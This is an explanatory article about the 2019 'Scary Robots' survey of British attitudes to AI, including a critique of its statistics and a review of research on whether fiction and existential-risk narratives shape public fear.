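# The "Scary Robots" survey: frightening stories about AI, public fear and the dispute over existential risk

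## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

*Scary Robots* is a survey of what people in the United Kingdom think about artificial intelligence (AI). Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented it in 2019 at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Cave and Dihal worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an interdisciplinary AI research centre at the University of Cambridge. Coughlan worked at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, and the respondents came from the BBC's survey panel.

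Cave and colleagues surveyed people to find out how many had come across common AI narratives, how they felt about them and whether they believed them. An AI narrative is any portrayal of AI, in fiction, news or science communication, that conveys what AI is or will do. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, applied the term to news coverage as well as films in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre. The survey's results are now part of a larger argument over whether frightening stories make people afraid of AI and whether that fear is misplaced.

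### Four hopes and four fears

The questions are based on a scheme that two of the survey's three authors had already developed. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) reviewed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. They paired them because the conditions that would fulfil a hope also make the matching fear possible, and which of the two comes about depends on control over the technology.

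For the survey, the authors turned each hope and each fear into one sentence beginning "AI might".

Immortality is the hope of living much longer because AI might "revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever". It is paired with Inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity in the process because AI might "enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human".

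Ease is the hope that AI will free people from drudgery. It might "make our day-to-day lives easier", since "we could ask computers to do more tasks for us". Obsolescence is the fear that people will no longer be needed. They might "become over reliant on machines", and AI might "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising".

Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires. AI might "become the perfect friend", one "there to listen whenever we need and ready to meet our every desire". Alienation is the fear that AI will do this so well that people "prefer AI interaction to human interaction".

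Dominance is the hope of power over others. In the survey's wording, AI might "help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons". Uprising is the fear that this power will turn against its owners, though the survey's wording was milder than the label: AI might "enable computers to become more powerful than us".

Respondents never saw the labels or the pairing. They read eight separate statements in random order and decided for themselves which were good news.

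The statements differ in how much they claim as well as in their subject. Ease describes computers doing "more tasks", which was already happening in 2019, while Immortality describes people living forever. The authors point out that four of the eight statements describe an extreme threshold like this, and that these four scored lower on recognition and likelihood than the statements about gradual change. A low score for Immortality may therefore reflect doubt about living forever more than doubt about AI in medicine.

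None of the eight statements mentions human extinction, which matters for the later debate about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Uprising comes closest, but computers could become more powerful than people without wiping them out, and nobody asked respondents which outcome they had in mind. An earlier British poll did ask about survival directly. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), the British Science Association found that 36% of the public saw the development of AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The eight statements also leave out present harms, meaning damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Obsolescence concerns jobs, but only as a future possibility.

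### How the survey worked

The market research company GfK managed an online panel of more than 20,000 people for the BBC, meant to represent the UK in geography and key demographics. Every member received an invitation, and 1,078, or about one in twenty, completed the survey. The team then weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the UK population.

Respondents answered the questions in a fixed order, starting with two warm-up questions about the devices they owned and the place of technology in their lives. Only 1% picked "technology scares me" as the statement that fitted them best. They were then asked whether they had heard of AI; 85% had, 11% had not and 4% did not know. Only the 85%, about 916 people, answered the remaining questions. They first described AI in their own words, as if to a friend. The researchers then showed them a working definition,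 roughly that AI is the development of computer systems for tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making decisions.

Respondents then read the eight statements, ticked the ones they had heard in the media or in conversation, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They also rated how likely each was on another ten-point scale and picked out those they expected to affect them personally within their lifetime. Finally, they said whether they felt able to influence how AI develops.

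Cave and colleagues reported scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" and 8 to 10 as "excited", and divided the likelihood scale at the same points. They gave no separate figure for people who answered 4 to 7.

| Narrative | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Average rating | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 7 | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 4 | 12% | 30% |
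| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 7 | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 3 | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 6 | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 4 | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 5 | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 3 | 30% | 16% |

### Recognition, feeling and belief

People knew the two narratives about automation best, with Uprising third. More men than women had heard of Uprising (48% against 39%), and the gap was wider for Dominance (37% against 23%). Cave and Dihal attribute this to science fiction, where both narratives are common and which has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. Uprising was also better known in the better-off and better-educated half of the class scale used in British market research (47%) than in the other half (39%). That surprised the authors, because the theme is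 so common in the tabloid press.

Only Ease and Immortality drew more excitement than concern. The other six drew more concern, including Dominance and Gratification, which the authors had classed as hopes. Concern about Dominance is easy to understand, since it involves smarter weapons. Concern about Gratification is more surprising because its wording is entirely positive, describing a perfect friend who always listens. Nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as were excited.

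The authors take this as support for the pairing. They think respondents looked past the cheerful wording of each hope and reacted to the scenario it shares with its fear. They add that people knew the two halves of each pair about equally well. The ratings of Gratification fit this account, but the recognition figures are weaker evidence. There are only four pairs, one of them (Uprising and Dominance) has a gap of 14 points, and Immortality and Inhumanity could both score low because both statements are extreme.

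Respondents ranked the scenarios differently by likelihood than by how they felt about them. They thought Ease and Dominance, both hopes, were the most likely, followed by Obsolescence and Uprising. For the other four, more people answered "unlikely" than "likely". In each age group, 52% to 58% expected Ease to affect them in their lifetimes. Only 20% to 23% expected Uprising to, although 45% of all respondents were worried about it.

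### What respondents wrote

Of the roughly 916 people who reached the question, 622 described AI in their own words. The authors counted 42% of those descriptions as plausible, meaning that they described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. A quarter (156) mentioned robots, 12% included a hope or a fear, and 14 mentioned fiction. One respondent wrote simply "scary robots", which gave the paper its title.

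About 261 people, or 24% of everyone who took the survey, offered a plausible definition of AI. The abstract gives the figure as 42% "of respondents", which is too high because it counts only the 622 people who answered the question. Those who skipped it may have known less about AI than those who answered, or may just not have wanted to type an answer. The figure for robots also falls, to about 14%, when measured against the whole sample.

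Cave and colleagues put more weight on the finding that 7.7% of respondents expressed anxiety when asked only to explain what AI is. If the base is again the 622, that is about 48 people. Thirty-six of the answers were just a short expression of unease, such as "scary" or "creepy". The researchers infer that a significant minority think AI is bad in itself, not only that it could go badly. One-word answers are weak evidence for so definite a view. They are better evidence of existing fear than the ratings in one respect, because people gave them unprompted, before seeing a list of statements that could have suggested the idea.

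Most respondents (61.8%) disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, regardless of which narratives they had heard of. Many older people attributed their lack of influence to their age, and one asked who would listen to an 80-year-old. Others thought the technology would advance whatever anybody did. Almost 30% said that nobody seeks or wants their views, and about as many felt excluded by their lack of technical knowledge. Respondents saw companies, scientists and government as in control, though some doubted that governments had much control either. A few thought consumers might have some influence through what they buy.

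### How far the headline claims hold

"Scary Robots" concludes that the British have a "markedly negative view" of AI. The table does show a negative view, but some of the summary sentences overstate the figures.

"Scary Robots" states that most respondents thought four of the narratives likely to come true. However, the published figures count only likelihood scores of 8 or above, and the highest, for Ease, was 48%. More people than that expected Ease to affect them personally, so the cut-off leaves out some who leaned towards "likely". Counting every score above the midpoint might produce the majority, but the paper does not include that count. Its closing sentence also states that in some parts of the world a majority see downsides "even in ostensibly utopian portrayals", but concern about the two hopes in question was 30% and 34%.

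Concern exceeded 50% for only two narratives, Obsolescence and Alienation, at 51% each. The authors had meant Obsolescence to be about work and Alienation about personal relationships, but they admit that, through an oversight, the Obsolescence statement mentioned jobs, relationships and socialising together. Somebody who gave it a 2 may have been thinking of redundancy or of loneliness, so it is risky to cite the survey as evidence that job loss is what worries the British most about AI.

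The paper also contains a statistical slip. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. A small value therefore counts as evidence of a difference, and researchers conventionally look for 0.05 or less. Cave and colleagues write that they describe results with a p-value "of 0.05 or higher", which would literally mean that they reported only the comparisons that failed the test. They almost certainly meant 0.05 or lower, since they go on to treat 0.05 as the mark of 95% confidence, but readers cannot check because the paper gives no p-values for individual comparisons.

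Some checks are possible from the published shares. Take the claim that Immortality excited more people than it concerned, 25% against 21%. A lead of this kind needs its own margin of error, because by chance a sample can contain too many excited people and too few concerned ones at once. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the formula for a simple random sample, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents:

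margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

For Immortality, excitement leads concern by 4 points, 25% to 21%. With 916 respondents, the margin of error on that lead is 1.96 × √(0.4584 / 916), or about 4.4 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 8 points, so the survey does not establish that Immortality excites more people than it worries. Because the shares are rounded, the exact lead could be anything from 3 to 5 points, and a lead near 5 would exceed this margin. However, weighting makes margins wider, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains. The other gaps between excitement and concern are at least 16 points, well beyond the margin of error, so Ease is the only narrative that clearly excited more people than it concerned.

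The average ratings are harder to make sense of. Immortality's is 7, but the highest possible mean is 6.91, which would require every excited respondent (25%) to choose 10, every concerned one (21%) to choose 3 and the remaining 54% to choose 7, the highest scores their groups allow. The paper gives averages as whole numbers, so a mean of 6.5 or more would appear as 7, which makes the printed figure possible but very hard to reach. If the excited group averaged 9 and the concerned group 2, everyone else would have to average about 7.1 to bring the mean up to 6.5, and their scores could not exceed 7.

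Gratification's average looks just as strange. It is 6, on the excited side of the scale, although far more people were concerned than excited. Obsolescence and Alienation have identical shares but averages of 3 and 4. The averages can't be medians either, because 51% of people rated Alienation at 3 or below, which rules out a median of 4. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and it is safer to rely on the shares, which the paper uses in its own argument.

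A deeper limitation is that somebody who finds AI both thrilling and alarming has to pick a number near the middle of the scale, as does somebody who does not care. Depending on the narrative, between 41% and 59% of respondents fell in that unreported middle. Later surveys suggest that many of them may have had mixed feelings. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 46% of people in the UK chose it, against 39% who were mainly concerned and 13% who were mainly excited. In November 2024, NatCen, a British social research institute, let people state both benefits and concerns for each use of AI.

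Cave and colleagues do not say how GfK recruited the members of its panel. If people signed themselves up, the usual margins of error, including the one worked out above, are not justified, because they depend on random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) notes in its report on online panels that researchers generally agree such opt-in panels have significant biases, which some try to remove by weighting. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's judgement that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". Even if the panel was well recruited, about nineteen in twenty members did not complete this survey, and weighting by age or class cannot correct for any special interest in technology among those who did.

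The answers also date from before most people had used a chatbot. *Generative AI and Audiences*, more recent research by Ipsos for the BBC, found that 98% of people in the UK had heard of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and that 58% had used it. Even so, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, published by King's College London in May 2026, reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. Of the 2,000 people surveyed, 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

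## Do stories like The Terminator cause the fear?

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels are about Skynet, a military computer system that becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. People often cite "Scary Robots" as evidence that such stories have made the public afraid of AI, but Cave and colleagues did not test that or ask respondents where their worry came from.

Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants to be loved, and two named *The Terminator*. "Scary Robots" calls this too few for valid conclusions and leaves it to later research to identify which stories gave people their ideas.

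The low count also does not show that the films had no influence, because respondents were explaining AI to an imaginary friend and had little reason to mention where their ideas came from. "Scary Robots" also suggests that many respondents mentioned robots partly because films tend to give AI a body.

The authors were surprised that poorer respondents knew the Uprising narrative less well than better-off ones, because tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with the T-800, the robot assassin from the Terminator films. They seem to have thought of poorer people as the tabloids' main readers, so if those pictures spread the idea, poorer respondents should have known it better. However, the gap was just as wide for the cheerful Ease narrative (known to 47.9% of poorer respondents and 56.2% of better-off ones), so better-off respondents may have come across more talk about AI of every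 kind. Respondents who had heard of Uprising also did not necessarily fear it, and the paper does not break concern down by class.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't cannot by itself show whether the films cause fear of AI. If the fans are more afraid, the films may have frightened them, but people who already distrust machines may also prefer films about dangerous ones. Something else, such as age, may also affect both what people watch and what they fear. The comparison could also miss a real effect of the films if people who love technology watch more science fiction, because their enthusiasm could offset the fear the films cause.

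An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who sees the film. The groups are alike on average beforehand, so a large enough difference afterwards can be attributed to the film. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not on AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. So fiction can change attitudes, but we can't reliably guess which ones.

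A weaker substitute is to survey the same people twice and check whether their viewing at the start predicts how their attitudes change. That makes it less likely that the attitudes caused the viewing, but a third factor could still cause both.

### Experiments with pictures, labels and films

The most direct test of Terminator imagery is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), a US survey experiment run in March 2020. It randomly assigned 1,936 participants to see different pictures and text. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. Other groups saw friendly real robots, household voice assistants or no picture. Separately from the pictures, participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, that it brings many dangers and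 "could spell the end of humanity", both messages or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

The pictures alone made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly lower support compared with no message (2.41 against 2.50), but people who read the warning were less supportive than people who read the promise (2.59).

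The pictures did matter a little in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got both the film villains and the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the voice assistants and the promise. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to make of the pictures until they read the text. But the two groups differed in both text and pictures, so the half-point gap can't be attributed to the film villains alone. Participants also saw the still images only once and answered questions straight afterwards. The experiment measured their support for AI, which a frightened person might still give.

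Changing the wording made just as little difference in a test by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who described it on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Critics had accused the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, of scaring people with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter asked half of 1,000 Americans about "killer robots" and the other half about "autonomous weapons". Any difference in their answers was within the margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40% of them strongly. The result is better evidence against blaming the slogan than against blaming the films, since the people who read "autonomous weapons" may have pictured a Terminator anyway.

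Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the effect of the films themselves, and summarised the results on Good Authority, a political science site. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, to remind them of the films, and half answered afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the keenest fans.

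The reminder was randomly assigned, so it probably did affect the fans' answers, but an effect that appears in only one subgroup needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The fans' greater opposition could have other causes, because being a fan was not randomly assigned. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mostly because of what the weapons do. Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, who presumably have better sources of information than films.

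For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a film, which none of these other researchers did, but it was a gentle one. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his care robot, or a science fiction comedy with no robots. Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to use a care robot for themselves or their relatives.

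Appel and colleagues present the result as evidence that science fiction makes people more accepting of new technology, but the evidence for this is weak. Willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher after the robot film, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, and the difference was no clearer two weeks later. The film did give students a clearer idea of what such robots are for, by a full point on a five-point scale. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers multiply these links together to get an indirect effect of 0.30, but only the first link came from random assignment. Students who already liked robots may have given favourable answers to all the questions. The researchers also acknowledge that a murderous robot may affect an audience differently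 from a kindly one.

### Surveys of people who watch science fiction

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, re-interviewed 1,205 participants from the experiment with the Terminator pictures about six months later. How much science fiction people watched predicted neither their support for AI in March nor how that support had changed by the autumn. But the most avid followers of technology news moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI, on the same 0 to 4 scale, than people who seldom followed it.

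The overall result combined effects in opposite directions. Among regular followers of technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive than people who never watched it (2.89 against 2.30). Among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). The authors suggest that fans learn from the news to see the menacing films as exaggerated, and that the menacing films are the ones people like to talk about. Both explanations are plausible guesses made after seeing the data. Three such combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

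The March survey also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, a question more likely than the British one to prompt mentions of films. Even so, only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people out of 1,936 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Some danger, such as job losses, surveillance or machines taking over, was mentioned by 13%. Only 1% mentioned both science fiction and a danger. Short answers may partly explain the small overlap, because someone who wrote just "Terminator" probably meant something negative. But heavier viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention a danger, while people who followed technology news were more likely to do so.

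Brewer and colleagues found that science fiction fans are no more hostile to AI than other people, while Young and Carpenter found that fans are more hostile to autonomous weapons. The difference in subject may explain this, since films about machines that kill people are much more relevant to weapons than to AI in general. The measures also differ. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people watched any science fiction, so *Star Trek* counted as much as *The Terminator*.

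*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports on another American survey from spring 2020, which asked 1,222 people where they got their information about AI and what they thought AI could do. About 19% thought it could take over the world. People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely to think so than people who did not. They were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

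Believing the films seemed to matter more than watching them. Nader and colleagues report that people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover, but the evidence for this is weak. In the published counts, 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic thought AI could take over (24%), against 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). A standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper gives 0.005, probably because its test also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed. People who found the portrayals realistic were also far more likely to be optimistic about AI (83% against 64%, among those who took a side), which does not fit well with the idea that films frighten people who take them seriously. For the Terminator films, 35% called the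 portrayal of AI realistic and 49% called it unrealistic.

Gender differences also count against the simple version of the theory. Cave and Dihal had suggested that men knew the Uprising narrative better because science fiction was aimed at boys. If exposure to such stories were the main source of fear, men should be more fearful than women, but in both American surveys women were more negative about AI. This does not settle the question, because men and women differ in many other ways.

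### People who know the story without having seen the film

People can be influenced by films they haven't seen, which weakens all these comparisons and shows up more clearly in interviews than in statistics. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others had picked up the idea of a robot takeover from friends or internet jokes.

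If people who never watch science fiction still absorb its plots, comparing them with fans will understate the stories' effect on everyone. Showing a picture of a Terminator to someone who has already seen dozens will understate it too. A null result in these studies means that a bit more exposure makes little difference. We cannot infer from it how people would feel about AI in a culture without stories about killer robots, and researchers cannot find such a culture to use as a control group.

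The interviews don't prove that films influenced the students, though. Vicsek and Pinter asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI, which encouraged them to mention films, and a person can use *The Matrix* to illustrate a fear that came from elsewhere. Most students treated the films as exaggerations with some truth in them. They found dystopias easier to describe than good futures, but generally thought the extreme versions were unlikely or one to two centuries away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so unfair.

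Vicsek and Pinter conclude that fiction shapes what people can imagine more than what they expect. This would explain why people readily mention films in conversation even though films rarely make a difference in the experiments. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian literature review, reaches the compatible conclusion that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI but that its effect on lay people depends heavily on context.

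### Is the coverage mostly frightening?

Most news stories about AI, at least in America, don't seem to be scary, although the argument that stories scare people usually assumes that most of them are. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories about AI from national newspapers and television news between March and October 2020, and found that 55% presented AI as a means of social progress and 33% as a danger running out of control. They cite several earlier analyses with the same overall result, including Obozintsev's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Delaware, *From Skynet to Siri*, and Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's study of three decades of the *New York Times*.

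People's views of AI differed from what they read about it. In the same year, when Americans were asked for their first thought about AI, 13% mentioned a danger and 9% a benefit. Either they gave more weight to the bad news than to the good, or their fears came from somewhere else. Fiction is one possible source, but so are conversation, experience of earlier technologies and people's own reasoning about what would happen to them if a machine could do their job.

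These studies mostly cover respectable American outlets, and they classify stories by their text. A British tabloid report on a new cancer scanner could count as positive while carrying a large picture of the T-800. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* draws on interviews with ten AI researchers in the UK, nine of whom brought up public portrayals that exaggerate the technology. One described a culture of reporting AI as though it came "from the films". The researchers' main complaint, though, was about claims that AI can do more than it can, which can raise hopes as easily as fears.

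The balance is less clear in fiction. Critics generally think that menacing machines outnumber friendly ones in films, but Brewer and colleagues point out that the accounts they rely on did not count them systematically. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

### Fear among people who now use AI

Fear of AI persists even though most people in the UK have now used it. In 2019, people had so little else to go on that it was reasonable to suppose they got their ideas about AI from films. In the British government's 2023 tracker survey, "scary" was among the most common single words people gave for AI. Pew in 2025 and King's College London in 2026 also found widespread worry. These surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether fear has risen or fallen since "Scary Robots".

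American polls go back further. On Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood's favorite monster* (2024), the journalist Shira Ovide pointed out that Americans were more optimistic about AI in the mid-1980s, when it existed mainly in science fiction, than they are now. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it did not immediately produce today's level of worry. People have become more doubtful since, possibly because of AI itself, forty more years of films, or a general loss of faith in technology companies.

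Ipsos found that 58% of people in Britain had used generative AI. In the King's College London survey, 41% said they were afraid of AI and seven in ten were worried about its economic effects. These figures don't show that people who use AI also fear it, because everyone who was afraid could in principle be among the 42% who had not used generative AI. Worry about the economy is too widespread to be confined to that group. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 28% of people have both used generative AI and worry about what it will do to the economy. Films cannot be filling a gap in these people's experience, as they might have in 2019, and the economic harm they worry about is different from the threat in *The Terminator*.

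This still does not rule fiction out as a cause. Somebody can use a chatbot every day, worry about losing their job because of what it can do, and also have a fear of machine takeover that began with a film. Vicsek and Pinter did half of their interviews with students before ChatGPT appeared and half with different students afterwards. The later group drew less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Using the technology had convinced some of them that the films were exaggerated, while others found the films more plausible because a machine could already hold a fluent conversation.

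## Do frightening stories distort public debate about AI?

A film could change which dangers of AI people talk about without making them more afraid of it. Cave and colleagues worry about both effects because they think public perceptions influence how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. "Scary Robots" opens with a House of Lords committee's view that many current hopes and fears about AI are "out of kilter with reality".

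The 2018 Royal Society report, which Cave and Dihal wrote with five colleagues, makes the case at greater length. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. It is not a systematic review of the evidence, so it is better read as an argument by well-informed people than as a set of findings.

### How stories could mislead a debate

The argument starts with storytellers, who tend to give intelligent machines human bodies, partly because people take themselves as the model of intelligence and partly because films need roles for actors. Storytellers also prefer extremes, because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes, and journalists in a hurry use familiar pictures. These pressures don't make the Terminator inevitable, since the usual picture of AI in Japan is Doraemon,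 a podgy, friendly blue robot cat.

Most people know little about AI, so they form their expectations of it from frightening stories and from the applications they have used. Politicians then respond to the stories, either because voters do or because the stories have shaped their own expectations too.

The Royal Society report describes several kinds of damage that false fears could do. Talk of implausible robots could overshadow present harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. People might refuse useful systems, and Cave and colleagues give better medical diagnosis as an example. Governments might stifle innovation with heavy regulation, or spend time regulating something that doesn't need it. Even a reasonable worry can distort the debate. If people discuss the future of work only as robots replacing workers one for one, they will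 overlook the new kinds of business that may change jobs just as much.

The authors also argue against exaggerated hopes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of America's atomic energy agency, promised that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing this as an example of hype decades later. Governments that expect AI to turn out well may leave it unregulated. According to Cave and colleagues, misplaced trust in AI has already exposed people to manipulation and loss of privacy. The Royal Society authors also blame hype for misdirecting research money into fashionable fields at the expense of others.

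"Scary Robots" does not put all the blame on novelists and film-makers. It quotes the AI researcher Margaret Boden, who thinks over-enthusiastic predictions by some AI professionals have excited journalists and "sometimes terrified" them.

### When fear helps, and what to do about the stories

Some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful because it pushed people in the field to make safety part of their culture. The Royal Society report concludes that even extreme fear can get researchers and regulators to consider safety early. However, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and reactors later had serious accidents, so the example mainly shows the value of fearing a real danger.

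The authors also reject any attempt to control what the public hears about AI, which they call "neither achievable nor desirable". They would rather add to the stories than suppress any. They want researchers to be open about how uncertain their forecasts are, and they want more women and people of colour among the writers and characters of stories about AI. They suggest new images of intelligence, such as ant colonies, and more stories about everyday uses of AI. They also call for public discussions that include researchers, and for media training for scientists. They think even the Terminator can be useful, as a familiar starting point for researchers to explain what AI is really like.

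Changing the pictures may do less now than it would have in 2018. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent language alone leads people to see a human-like mind in a chatbot, even though it has no body.

The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, gives another reason for diversifying the stories: to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". This goal is different from accuracy, because stories that restore confidence will also distort the debate if some of the fears turn out to be justified.

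### What can be tested, and what is a judgement

Researchers can test several steps of this argument. They can measure what share of stories are frightening, though this varies by place and time. American coverage in 2020 was mostly positive, but Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses. Researchers could also check whether hospitals adopt diagnostic AI more slowly where people fear it more. Neither "Scary Robots" nor the Royal Society report gives an example of a useful AI system that people rejected because of a false fear.

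No survey can establish which fears are false, because that depends on what AI will do. The Royal Society authors thought most stories dealt either with a very small part of AI research or with things "decades if not centuries away". Cave and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint, since experts disagree widely about AI's potential.

Expert judgements of this kind can also go out of date quickly. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). One scientist dismissed the threats of both human extinction and job losses, saying that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can. By 2024, researchers were listing job losses among AI's immediate risks. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* page, now archived, carries a notice that its content may not reflect the Society's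 current position.

Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. They interviewed experts, many of whom believe this, but did not study the public.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk, including scientists' warnings and films, draws concern away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses in advance.

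Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group's headlines were about the existential risks of AI, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large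 their impact would be. Not every study included all three ratings.

The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. Testing many hypotheses makes false positives more likely, so Hoes and Gilardi also report p-values adjusted for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
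| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less clear on the ten-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Five of the seven results for present harms are too uncertain to show a rise or a fall, and in the one clear result, from Study 1, concern rose. In Study 3, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential risks.

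The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05). This result also best fits what critics fear. Somebody who has just read about human extinction may still believe that AI spreads misinformation but think that misinformation matters less by comparison.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among the people it sampled. But the two results are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance would usually produce. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. The questions also differed, as people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen present harm and people in Study 3 rated them all. Repeating Study 3 in Britain would help show whether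 the fall was a fluke.

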